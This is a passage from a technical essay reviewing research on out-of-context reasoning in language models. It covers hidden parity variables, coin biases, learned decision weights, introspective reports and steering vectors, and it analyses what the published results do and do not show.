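The table shows the eleven tests. In these examples, HKDHS, NMHML, TXJDT and WQQKG are 1, and OKNDB, RDLLW, UHYCS and ZAQMU are 0. (Two of the three training documents printed in the paper have answers that contradict this assignment, so they are probably only illustrations of the format.)

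| Test | Example | Correct answer | Prompts | Worked examples in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sums | A new sum of four, five or six terms | 0 or 1 | 800 | No |
| Other lengths | `(HKDHS + OKNDB + TXJDT) % 2` | 0 | 800 | No |
| Sums with known numbers | `(HKDHS + 0 + 0) % 2` | 1 | 600 | No |
| Sums with known variables | `t ^ n ^ f ^ ZAQMU ^ HKDHS`, after setting t, n and f to 0 | 1 | 600 | No |
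| Printing in code | `print(NMHML)` | 1 | 100 | No |
| Printing in words | What is the value of NMHML? | 1 | 100 | No |
| String formatting | `print('num_{}'.format(OKNDB))` | num_0 | 100 | Yes |
| Division | `print(TXJDT / 3)` | 0.3333333333333333 | 100 | Yes |
| If-statement | Print "Song" if TXJDT is 1, otherwise "Fox" | Song | 400 | Yes |
| Equality | Is TXJDT equal to ZAQMU? | False | 100 | No |
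| Naming a variable | Which of TXJDT, OKNDB, UHYCS and WQQKG has the value 1? | TXJDT or WQQKG | 100 | Yes |

The first two tests repeat the training task, but the second uses sums of one to three or seven to eleven terms. The next two combine one, two or three hidden variables with values given in the prompt. When there is only one hidden variable, the correct answer is its value if the known values add up to an even number and the opposite value if they add up to an odd number, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the value it has learned.

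The two printing tests are the reflection questions. Even the one written in words begins with a line of Python that imports the variable, as the training documents do, so it is closer to the training format than an ordinary question about NMHML would be.

The other tests also require the model to use the value. For the if-statements, the researchers drew the two words from a list of 98 and sometimes tested for 0 instead of 1, so a model couldn't do well by always printing the first word. In the naming test, two of the four variables have the requested value, and either name counts as correct.

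To pass the equality test, a model only has to state in words the parity of two variables, that is, whether they are equal. A model with every bit flipped would still answer every question correctly, so good results on this test alone would not show that a model knew any individual value.

### Why some prompts included worked examples

Every answer in the training data was 0 or 1. Fine-tuning biased the models so strongly toward these two answers that they became worse at tasks requiring any other. Treutlein and colleagues therefore put solved examples before the real question in four of the tests. A division example might set a new variable to 1 and show that dividing it by 4 gives 0.25.

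The examples showed the model what kind of answer to give, but they used only variables whose values the prompt defined, so they contained no information about the eight hidden ones. The model still inferred the hidden values out-of-context, but the four tests don't show that a model would have used those values without a reminder of the format.

The equality test had no such examples, although it requires the answer "True" or "False".

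The researchers scored each prompt by drawing ten answers and counting how many were correct. They excluded refusals but counted other invalid answers as wrong. Suppose a model answers if-statement questions with a number instead of a word 40% of the time, and chooses the right word in 80% of the remaining cases. Its score is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two words.

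The shuffled-prompt baseline also falls, to 30% in this example, so the 48% is still evidence of learning. But the gap is only 18 percentage points, compared with 30 for a model that chose equally well and always gave a valid answer. Differences in formatting can therefore make one model seem to know more than another.

Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in their overview charts by counting only valid answers, which puts the baseline at 50%. The detailed charts for the eleven tests also include invalid answers.

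### How the models scored

GPT-3.5 scored above its baseline on every test. The score was 80% on both printing tests, so asking in code or in words made little difference on average. Invalid answers probably account for little of the remaining 20%, because a printed value is a 0 or a 1, as in training.

GPT-4 scored higher, and its baseline was close to 50%, so it rarely gave an invalid answer. This could explain some of its advantage in the detailed chart, but not all of it, because GPT-4 was also ahead in the overview chart, which excludes invalid answers. The two models did about equally well on the held-out sums.

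The researchers also gave the original GPT-3.5 up to 200 training documents in the prompt, without fine-tuning it. This worked much less well than fine-tuning. The model scored close to 60% overall, but below its own baseline on almost every test, and it couldn't even do the held-out sums. An ideal solver would need only about 20 documents, but the model had to answer immediately, without first combining the equations in writing.

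Both sizes of Llama 3 scored above the baseline too. The smaller model was better at printing values, while the larger one was better at string formatting and if-statements. This may be because the smaller model learned the values more reliably and the larger one was better at using them.

The worked examples are another possible explanation. Both tests that favoured the larger model included them, and neither printing test did. The larger model may have been better at following examples, or may have needed them more after fine-tuning. Adding worked examples to the printing tests and removing them from the others could help separate these explanations. Both sizes also trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited one better.

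### How new were the held-out sums?

A model might predict held-out sums perfectly without computing them from the variables' values. There are only eight variables, and two copies of the same one cancel, so the answer depends only on which variables occur an odd number of times.

Eight variables have 256 subsets. A sum of at most six terms can't leave seven or eight variables after cancelling, which excludes nine subsets. Every document in the training data therefore reduces to one of the other 247, including the empty subset, whose parity is always 0. The next table shows how often each subset occurs on average in 32,000 documents if the three lengths are equally common. These figures and the other calculations in the rest of this section are not from *Connecting the Dots*.

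| Variables left after cancelling | Number of subsets | Documents for each subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 698 |
| 1 | 8 | 240 |
| 2 | 28 | 356 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 |
| 4 | 70 | 141 |
| 5 | 56 | 39 |
| 6 | 28 | 29 |

Even the rarest subsets occur about 29 times each, so a model could learn to cancel repeated names and then memorise 247 one-bit answers. It would get every held-out sum right without adding up the values of the variables.

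The model might not need to cancel anything. The text of a held-out prompt differs from that of every training prompt, but the difference may be only in syntax. About 40% of randomly generated sums contain the same names in the same order as some training document, and about 99% contain the same names if we ignore order.

Testing the model on sums of other lengths makes memorising whole sums harder, because it saw none of those lengths in training. But this hardly tests new subsets of the variables. If the researchers drew the names with replacement, as they did for training, fewer than 5% of sums with seven to eleven terms leave seven or eight variables after names cancel. A model that could cancel names in longer sums could look up nearly all the others among the same 247 answers.

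Eight of the memorised answers would be the hidden values themselves. A model that has learned the answer to A + B + B + C + C has in a sense learned the value of A, but it may have stored that answer as one of many facts about sums, with no connection to a question about A alone. The printing tests check for this connection, so they are better evidence that the model has learned the values than the held-out sums are.

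A stricter held-out test would exclude whole subsets. For example, researchers could remove every document that reduces to HKDHS + OKNDB + TXJDT, whatever its length or syntax, and do the same for 30 other subsets. A model that had learned the eight values and could add them would still get those sums right, while one that had only memorised answers would be at chance.

### What does 80% mean?

A model that gives every hidden value a probability of 0.8 and one that knows some of them and guesses the rest can have the same average. If a fraction *f* of the variables are known for certain and the model is at 0.5 on all the others, the average probability of the correct value is

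*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*) = 0.8, so *f* = 0.6

This means knowing about five of the eight variables would be enough. The differences could also be between runs. Six of the ten GPT-3.5 models might have learned everything and the other four nothing.

The product formula for parities gives a way to test some of these possibilities. If a model's beliefs about the variables are independent and each is right with probability 0.8, its answer for a sum with three variables left is right with probability

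½ + ½(2 × 0.8 − 1)³ = ½ + ½ × 0.6³ ≈ 0.61

For the whole mixture of training sums, the corresponding figure is about 63% if the model cancels repeated names, but only about 54% if it treats each occurrence of a name as a separate guess. The table compares this with other ways to reach 80% on the printing tests. The equality scores assume that all answers are valid and that each question compares two different variables.

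| What the models learned | Printing a value | Held-out sums | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value with probability 0.8, independently | 80% | 63% | 68% |
| Five values for certain, three not at all | 81% | 62% | 68% |
| All values in six runs, none in four | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All values in eight runs, every bit flipped in two | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| All sums, but with errors in 20% of printed values | 80% | 100% | Unknown |

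The first two rows are nearly identical, so the average score on held-out sums could not show whether a model was moderately confident in all the values or knew only some of them. But it could rule out both possibilities. In either case, a model would do much worse on sums than on printing, because an error in any one of the remaining variables can make the answer wrong.

The chart of GPT-3.5's results shows its score on held-out sums without a printed value. A member of the team has said that the models in *Connecting the Dots* were significantly more reliable at predicting their training data than at stating what they had inferred. If this was true of the parity task, the first two rows can't be right, since they imply the opposite.

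The first row is also hard to reconcile with how a model would learn from these documents. The data contain no noise, so raising a correct belief beyond 0.8 improves a model's predictions. Once the beliefs of the toy learner described earlier reach 0.8, even sums with several variables push them strongly towards the truth. All eight values would end up near 0.8 only if training happened to stop at that point, and this would have to happen in most of the runs. This is only a weak argument, though, because a language model may not learn like the toy learner.

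The fourth row describes the flipping problem. A learner that used only the even-length documents would pick the true or the flipped assignment at random, and would get at least eight of ten runs right 5.5% of the time, so the 80% alone doesn't quite rule out luck. But a model that had picked the flipped assignment would keep making errors on the five-term documents, which are a third of its training data.

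The same row would also fit a single model that was uncertain which of the two assignments was true. If it considered the true one 80% likely and the flipped one 20% likely, it would give each value a probability of 0.8, but its beliefs would not be independent, because if one value was wrong, all the others would be wrong too. It would get 93% on held-out sums, compared with 63% for a model with independent beliefs of the same strength.

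In the last row, the models do everything right except print the values. They might have memorised the sums and only partly connected them with individual variables, or they might use the correct values in sums but fail to give some of them when the question takes another form.

The published averages don't settle which explanation is right. The error bars in the charts show how uncertain the averages are given the differences between runs, but not how much the variables differ within a run. The raw answers could settle much of the question. Each model answered 100 printing prompts in code ten times each, which gives about 125 answers per variable. That would be enough to easily tell a variable that a model gets right 80% of the time from one that it always gets right or merely guesses.

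The raw answers would also show whether 80% confidence was calibrated. If a model gave the correct value a probability of 0.8 for every variable, its most probable answer would always be correct, so it would be underconfident. If it gave its preferred value a probability of 0.8 for each of ten variables and was wrong about two, it would be calibrated, but its average probability for the correct value would be only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. To average 80% while calibrated, a model has to be more than 80% confident about some variables. It could, for example, be certain of five and undecided about three, as in the second row.

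### Has anyone repeated the parity task?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on other models. Evans lists four papers under inductive out-of-context reasoning in the 2026 reading list. One is *Connecting the Dots* itself, and two, by Betley and colleagues, are mainly about the traits and behaviour that models pick up from fine-tuning. In the fourth, Wang and colleagues reused the city and function tasks but left out the parity task.

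The Llama 3 results are therefore the only published check on whether the effect depends on OpenAI's models or its fine-tuning service. They suggest it does not, although the Llama models received far more training examples. Treutlein and colleagues released their code and used a single A100 graphics processor for each run with the 8B model, so repeating this part of the experiment should be fairly cheap.

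## Do models state the values that they use?

A model can predict its training data well and still answer questions about the hidden value badly. GPT-4 predicted coin flips and parities no better than GPT-3.5 but answered questions about the hidden values better, and *Connecting the Dots* reports the same pattern for mixtures of two functions. GPT-4 also predicted better only in the task with hidden cities, where its distance estimates were off by about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5.

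Models with equal prediction scores may not have learned equally well. GPT-3.5 predicted the mixtures of functions almost perfectly, so GPT-4 had little room to do better, even if it had learned the functions better. The coins are better evidence because both models' predictions were well away from the true bias, which left GPT-4 room to improve. Its predictions were no better than GPT-3.5's, yet it was much better at saying which coins were fair.

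### Definitions that disagree with predictions

In the hidden functions task, GPT-3.5 had to write a definition of each of the 19 functions it had learned. A reader of the online discussion of the paper asked whether a model's definitions agree with its own predictions. One of the researchers checked by comparing two scores for each combination of model and function. One score was for predicting outputs from inputs outside the training range, which ran from −99 to 98, and the other was for defining the function correctly. The correlation between them was only about 0.16. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no such trend.)

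One model that had learned to multiply by 1.75 scored 82% outside the training range, but the definitions it wrote included multiplying by 1.5, 2, 2.8 and 3.5. Its predictions fitted the true function much better than these definitions, so it can't have been using the definitions to predict.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than this example. The researcher thought that many errors outside the training range looked like noise or faulty arithmetic, and a model that has learned a function but miscalculates will score low on prediction and high on definition. Functions also differ in how hard they are to compute and to write down.

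The wrong definitions were still often partly right. For the function that adds 5, GPT-3.5 often answered that the function adds 1, 2 or 3. It had the right operation and roughly the right size of number, much as the coin models picked the correct side but not the correct probability. For the function that subtracts 1, it gave a correct definition about 65% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues do not know why the results for the two functions differed so much.

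### Hidden weights behind choices

The closest later test with hidden numbers comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a hidden weight between −100 and 100 says how much the decision-maker likes or dislikes more of each one. Macbeth picks the option with the higher total

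*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is the normalised value of an attribute and each *w* is its weight. The researchers drew all 500 weights at random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The training data contained the options and the choices but not the weights. They then gave each model 50 new choices per decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained its answers. These estimated weights correspond to the bias that a model learns for a coin.

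To get the stated weights, the researchers showed the model another pair of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, without letting it write down a choice. They did this ten times for each decision-maker, in separate prompts, and averaged the answers. The model therefore couldn't infer its weights from its own choices.

As a control, they asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been trained on the choices. If common sense about condos were enough to guess the weights, the original models should have done well too.

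| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and weights in the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in its choices and weights it stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in its choices and weights the original model stated | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The fine-tuned models had learned enough about the weights to describe them with some accuracy, and common sense explains very little of that accuracy. But their choices matched the weights much more closely than their descriptions did.

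Measurement error could explain some of the gap. Fifty choices are not many for estimating five weights, and errors in the estimates lower their correlation with the stated weights. These errors also lower the correlation with the hidden weights, so the size of that correlation limits how much of the gap they can explain. Even if GPT-4o had learned the hidden weights perfectly, and measurement error accounted for the whole difference between 0.84 and 1, the correlation between the weights it uses and the weights it states would be only 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.64. For GPT-4o-mini it would be 0.57. (These calculations and the others about these correlations are not from *Self-Interpretability*.)

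A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights match the weights in the choices only loosely. If both followed bell curves centred on zero, a stated weight would have the right sign about two thirds of the time.

### Practice at stating weights

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give accurate reports. They used one example for each of 50 decision-makers, with the hidden weights as the correct answer, and tested the models on the other 50. Then they swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlation between the weights in the models' choices and the weights they stated rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest such correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

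The improvement carried over to weights that the researchers had not trained into the models. They made up 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and did not train the models on their choices, so the models had to rely on what they already associated with the character and the product. Training on reports for the original 100 decision-makers raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

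This makes it unlikely that the practice only taught the models facts about particular decision-makers. But it may have taught them something fairly superficial. The models have to state how heavily they weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, and the prompt doesn't explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might answer 80 for noise level, although its weight is −80. A few examples would correct this misunderstanding for old and new decision-makers alike, without giving the model any better access to its weights. Comparing only the sizes of the stated and actual weights would show how much of the improvement came from correcting the signs.

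The new decision-makers are also a weaker test because their weights are not random. Common sense about cereal could guide both the choices and the reports.

### What a correlation leaves out

Like discrimination, correlation ignores scale. Suppose a model predicts heads with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three coins but states 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The correlation is perfect, but two of the stated values are off by 0.25. Stated values can also be nearly right but poorly correlated. A model that states 0.76 for a 0.7 coin and 0.74 for a 0.8 coin is off by only 0.06 each time, but the correlation across the two coins is −1.

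Ignoring the scale of the weights is reasonable because the choices don't determine it. Doubling all five of Macbeth's weights would leave every choice the same, so even a perfect learner could find only the ratio between two weights, not whether they are 80 and 40 or 40 and 20. The unknown scale does little to explain the low correlations, because a learner that stated the right proportions for every decision-maker, at one standard overall size, would still reach a correlation of about 0.98 with the hidden weights.

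A coin's bias has a definite scale, so we can measure how far a model's stated value, such as 0.8, is from the true one. A test of coins should therefore report the size of the errors as well as any correlation. The results for GPT-4o don't show that it could state a coin's bias to within 0.1.

### Reporting a tendency

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as risky or cautious choices. The models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy, although the training data never described it. This is further evidence that a model can state something it has learned only from examples.

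But whether a model is risk-seeking or risk-averse is more like which side a coin favours than how biased the coin is. To match the hidden-weights experiment, researchers would have to train models to accept different amounts of risk and compare the level each model states with its choices.

### When the probability is in the prompt

Other studies compare stated and sampled probabilities without hiding the value. They find the opposite pattern, with the statement better than the behaviour.

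Arabi and colleagues gave their small Qwen model descriptions of random processes from six families, including biased coins. The model had to draw an outcome in some prompts and name the distribution and its parameters in others. For five of the six families, it named both correctly in 90% to 100% of cases, but its draws from those families were far off, with median errors between 0.37 and 0.82. The error is the distance between the sampled and correct distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the distance expected by chance from a perfect sampler.

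However, naming the parameters was easy. One prompt describes repeated trials "each succeeding with probability 0.551" and asks for the parameter, so the model only has to recognise the process and copy the number. The model did poorly on a harder test, which asked it to work out and list the outcomes and their probabilities for 100 distributions from other families. Most of the lists were unusable, and the usable ones had a median distance of 0.71 from the correct distribution, not corrected for chance.

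Larger models can do more. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe five distributions given in the prompt, and its descriptions were 0.03 from the targets on average, compared with 0.52 for its samples.

Arabi and colleagues also trained the small model to sample correctly. Their method rewards a draw when its outcome is too rare among the model's other draws and penalises it when the outcome is too common. For the coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, this lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. Training can therefore narrow the gap between what a model can state and what it does by changing its behaviour as well as its statements.

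In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on about 1,300 scenarios with dice, coins, arbitrary choices and medical statistics. They presented each scenario both as a multiple-choice question about a probability and as a text that stops just before the outcome. For the unfinished text, they read the probability of each possible outcome from the model's next-token probabilities.

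In one scenario, the prompt describes the sizes of two groups of hospital workers and how common burnout, anxiety and depression are in each. It then introduces Sam, a hospital worker whose group is unknown. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct probability that Sam has anxiety, 11%, with 99.96% confidence. But when it completed a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, its probability of answering "anxiety" was 99.08%, although burnout is more likely. In the explanation that followed, it calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, and still called anxiety the most likely.

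The models were also bad at choosing evenly. When a prompt said that two options, A and B, were equally likely, the ten models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. With six equally likely options, they gave A a probability between 0.24 and 0.79 instead of the correct 0.17.

These two failures are different. A completion that names the most likely condition has one correct answer, so a probability near 1 would have been fine if Llama had chosen the right condition. A choice between equally likely options should be random, so a probability of 0.99 is itself the error. Mondal and colleagues treat both as failures to use stated probabilities when generating text.

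None of the scenarios required the model to learn a value from training examples, so they do not show how well a model can state a hidden value.

Two further experiments come somewhat closer, because the model has to rely on knowledge from its training. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how Americans would answer 100 survey questions, without giving it the results. The average distance between its direct estimates and the real distributions was 0.22. When it answered as 100 imaginary people and the researchers added up the answers, the distance was 0.46. But the model may have read reports of such surveys that gave percentages, so its knowledge need not have come from individual answers.

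Arabi and colleagues included prompts that leave out the probabilities. In some, the model has to infer them from the contents of an urn described in the prompt, and in others from what it knows about opinion in a particular country. Practice on prompts that state the probabilities reduced the sampling error on these prompts by 56% to 69%. Only the questions about countries depend on what the model learned earlier, and the study didn't control what the model saw during that learning.

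Across these experiments, models tend to handle a probability better in the form in which they received it. When the prompt states a number, models can easily repeat it but have trouble producing outcomes with the right distribution. When they learn a number only from its effects, as with a hidden weight, it influences their choices more reliably than their statements. The coin results fit this pattern only partly, because the models also learned the wrong probability for predicting flips.

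### An imperfect readout or a separate guess?

The value a model states is related to the value in its predictions, but the two often differ. One possible explanation is that the model uses the same information for both and loses precision when it puts that information into words. Another is that fine-tuning separately changes how the model describes the coin or decision-maker, which moves its statements in the right direction without basing them on the information behind its predictions.

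Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. They write that fine-tuning on choices may have had the side effect of making the models describe the weights accurately, without any "looking inward". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly objects that a model could store a fact about its preferences during fine-tuning and retrieve it when asked, without monitoring the process behind its choices.

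The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about errors. If a statement is a readout, its errors should partly follow the errors in the model's behaviour, but they need not if the statement is a separate guess.

| Situation | Imperfect readout | Separate guess |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained on the same flips learn biases of 0.91 and 0.97 | The second tends to state a higher number | No consistent difference |
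| Further training changes a model's learned bias | The stated bias changes with it | The stated bias may stay where it is |
| A parity model uses the wrong value for a variable in its sums | It tends to state the same wrong value | It may state the right value |

The published results for the coins don't show whether the model's stated values are separate guesses or noisy readouts of the values it uses, because the rescoring against the learned bias was inconclusive. For the function that multiplies by 1.75, the stated definitions are a little easier to explain as separate guesses, since the model wrote several different ones while its predictions mostly followed one function. But a very noisy readout of a single value could produce the same spread of definitions.

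The data from the choices allow a more direct test. GPT-4o's choices did not follow the hidden weights exactly, so one can ask whether its statements were closer to the hidden weights or to the weights it actually used. Suppose the statements depended only on the weights in its choices, plus unrelated error. Their correlation with the hidden weights would then be

0.54 × 0.84 ≈ 0.45

Now suppose that the statements and the choices were two separate products of training, connected only because both reflect the hidden weights. The correlation between statements and hidden weights, multiplied by 0.84, would then have to give 0.54, so it would be

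0.54 / 0.84 ≈ 0.64

*Self-Interpretability* does not report this correlation, but anyone could calculate it from the paper's public data. A correlation near 0.45 would favour a readout, while one near 0.64 would be harder to interpret, because errors in estimating the weights from 50 choices also raise the correlation. Several hundred choices per decision-maker would make the test much more reliable.

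Later work on learned preferences gives some support to the readout explanation, at least for models that report accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used attribution patching, which estimates how much different parts of a network contribute to an answer. The contributions during a decision and during a report were significantly more alike in models that reported accurately than in other models. Using the same stored preference for both tasks would explain this similarity, but some of it could come from other steps that both tasks need, such as recognising the decision-maker's name.

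Another experiment shows that information can be present in a network without reaching its answers. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers interfered with the internal activity of eight models and asked the models to report the interference. The reports were no better than random guessing. Simple classifiers that read the same internal activity detected the interference with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, where chance was 50%. In one model, the yes-or-no reports were useless, but the confidence attached to them gave some information about whether interference had occurred.

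That result resembles the coin models' answers to the question about 0.7 and 0.8, where only the strength of the preference for 0.8 differed with the bias a model had trained on. The comparison is limited because interference with a network's activity is temporary, while a coin's bias is something the model has learned. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to detect this kind of interference, it did so almost perfectly, even on new examples. Models without this training may fail because they lack a connection between the information and the answer, which fine-tuning can create.

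The two explanations may also apply to the same model at different times. Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reports can emerge after sustained fine-tuning on decisions alone. A model could at first make the right choices but guess when describing them, and later use the same knowledge for both. Treutlein and colleagues questioned their coin and parity models only after training. Asking for the bias or the variables' values at regular intervals during training would show whether the statements improve along with the predictions or later.

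## Where and when does the model work out the hidden value?

A fine-tuned model that answers a question about the coin KLS may have estimated the coin's bias during training and stored the estimate under the coin's name. Or it may have memorised training examples and worked out the bias from them when asked. In the second case, the model has to do both the recall and the inference in a single forward pass (the one run through the network that produces the next token), because it can't write down any steps. Evans allows for both possibilities. The 2026 primer says the reasoning happens in the forward pass when a model combines two facts, and partly in training when a model learns a compact way to represent many examples.

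For coins, the two accounts are more similar than they sound. The 1,500 documents about a coin contain only 30 different texts, two for each code variant, repeated in fixed proportions. A model is unlikely to store 80 identical texts as separate memories. It more plausibly learns how likely each of two answers is for each of 15 prompts, so most of the counting is done before anyone asks about the bias. To answer by recall, the model would then only have to use some of these probabilities. Parities require more computation when the question is asked, because the model would usually have to retrieve several sums that share variables and cancel terms between them.

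### Putting the evidence in the prompt

The original GPT-3.5 did badly on the parity questions when it was given training documents in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. Treutlein and colleagues ran the same comparison for coins, and the model essentially failed there too. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little or no difference, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not the problem.

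They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably did not infer the values when questioned. A model with the examples in its prompt can read every one verbatim, while a model relying on memory must first retrieve them and then do the same inference in the network's remaining layers. If GPT-3.5 can't infer the values from examples in its prompt, it presumably can't infer them from memory either, so the values must have formed during fine-tuning.

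This argument holds only if the prompts contained enough information. They did, so GPT-3.5 failed at the computation. If all 200 documents concern the coin in the question, an ideal observer can tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 95% accuracy, and ten flips are usually enough to show which side a coin favours. Eight suitable parities determine all eight bits, and by the counting argument used earlier for 20 documents, twelve random ones would do so about 90% of the time.

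It is less certain that the fine-tuned models would have failed at the same computation, because fine-tuning changes a model's skills as well as its knowledge. The parity models had been trained on 32,000 examples of adding hidden bits, while the original GPT-3.5 first saw the task in the prompt. A fairer control would take a model already fine-tuned on one set of variables and show it documents about a new set. If it still failed, lack of training on the task could not be the reason.

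The control is also weakest for GPT-4, the model that did best. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at learning from the prompt on every task, but *Connecting the Dots* gives no scores for GPT-4 with coins or parities in its prompt. The researchers didn't try to improve the prompts because they had chosen the tasks to demonstrate learning through fine-tuning.

Another experiment supports their conclusion. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes four models, including GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They could recall each fact perfectly and combine two of them if they wrote out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance at combining them. A model that can't combine two recalled facts without writing out the steps is unlikely to solve a system of recalled equations without doing so.

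That limit may not hold for current models. Evans's reading list describes 2025 blog posts by Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update on this earlier work. One of the posts reports that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing anything down. Those facts came from the models' original training, though, which may have included each one many times and in many wordings.

### Newer models and flips in the prompt

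*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports much better results when the coin flips are in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues used small open-weight models, several of them newer than GPT-3.5, and wrote the flips as a plain English sentence. Three flips improved the models' predictions considerably, and 100 flips brought them closer still to the coin's true bias, though they did not fully match it.

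The researchers also changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%, and followed the models' predictions. An ordinary Bayesian observer who assumes a constant coin adds each flip to a running count. The models' predictions fitted a version of this rule that gradually forgets:

α ← γα + 1 after heads, β ← γβ + 1 after tails, and P(heads) = α / (α + β)

The count that does not receive the new flip is also multiplied by γ. If γ is 1, earlier flips keep their full weight. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for one version of Gemma 2 to 0.91 for one version of Mistral 7B.

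An average in which each flip counts γ times as much as the next has the same random error as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) flips, which is about two flips for the lowest value of γ and 21 for the highest. With 21 flips, you can nearly always tell which side a 0.7 coin favours, but you can tell 0.7 from 0.8 only about 70% of the time. Recent flips were more informative in this sequence because the coin changed, so the models may discount older flips less when it doesn't.

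*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and found a different error. Seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models saw up to 100 coin flips and had to predict the next one. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 1.

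These results weaken the argument from GPT-3.5's failure, at least for coins and for newer models. If a model can estimate a bias in one pass from flips in the prompt, we can no longer rule out that it does the same with flips memorized in training. But the results don't show that any model does this, and they concern predictions of the next flip, not statements of the bias. Neither study tested parities.

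The overshoot in BayesBench resembles that of the fine-tuned models, which learned 0.97 for a true bias of 0.8. Overshooting therefore can't be unique to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although it may have a different cause when the flips are in the prompt.

### A new name for a concept the model already has

If the value forms during training, fine-tuning may add less than it seems to. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris before it was fine-tuned on data about "City 50337". One proposal is that fine-tuning only links the new name to the model's existing concept of Paris, which makes everything it has learned about Paris available. This would explain why models fine-tuned only on distances and directions could pick a common food of the hidden city's country. They gave the right dish an average probability of 57% when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

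Wang and colleagues tested this proposal on Gemma 3 12B, using the hidden cities and hidden functions. They first trained a LoRA update in a single layer and recorded what it added to the model's internal activity at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The 40 added vectors nearly all lay along the same line. The update had learned to push the model in almost one fixed direction, although it could have responded differently to every token.

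A fixed vector of this kind is called a steering vector. The researchers extracted it from the update, removed the update, and added only the vector. For the function 3*x* + 2, the vector matched the update in early layers, but the results varied more and the model generalized less well to new kinds of question.

They then trained a vector from scratch without LoRA, keeping all of the model's weights frozen. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens. The best of these vectors did as well as LoRA or better on the test questions.

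This is good evidence for storage, at least in this model. Training changed only this vector, and the vector is the same for every question. Anything the model learned about City 50337 must therefore be in the vector before anyone asks what people eat there.

In a related experiment, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the vectors that represent those tokens, so anything the models learned was stored in those vectors. The training examples described relations between the tokens, such as one being equal to another, and the test asked about relations that followed from these. The models mostly beat chance, but their results were inconsistent across different wordings. The paper concludes that the core of the reasoning happens during training. Equality is particularly relevant here because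 many parity documents reveal nothing else.

Wang and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning finds the model's own concept. If it did, the learned vector for a city should resemble the difference between the model's activity on the city's real name and on its codename. This difference works as a steering vector in early layers. But when the researchers measured the resemblance for the functions, the learned vectors pointed in very different directions from the corresponding differences. Vectors from separate training runs on the same function also had little in common.

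Perhaps many vectors have the same effect because later layers ignore most of the differences between them. Or the learned vectors may produce the right answers without using the ordinary concept. Looking at which words a vector promotes doesn't help much. A vector trained to make the model cautious promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering", but the one for Tokyo promoted unrelated fragments.

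The mixture task shows that a model can also learn a hidden structure that has no name. Each document gives three input-output pairs from one of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues found that the models identified the right pair of functions more often than chance, though not often. The models did better when the test began with a prompt in the training format with the outputs blacked out, so what they learned may be tied to the prompt's format.

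### What coins and parities would need

Wang and colleagues did not test coins or parities, so we have to work out what the proposal would require of them.

In the parity task, the model must link each variable's name to 0 or 1, which any model that can read Python has used many times. Forming the right links is hard because they have to form together, unless documents that reduce to a single variable allow some to form first, as they did for the toy learner. In the city task, the model can learn each link independently, because representing City 50337 as a little closer to Paris immediately improves the predicted distances.

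A model needs a graded quantity to represent a coin's probability of heads, and it could represent one in at least two ways. It could link KLS to a number, such as 80%, or it could link KLS to heads, with a strength that depends on how often heads came up. These two representations would make different questions easy to answer.

| Question | KLS linked to the number 80% | KLS linked to heads with some strength |
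|---|---|---|
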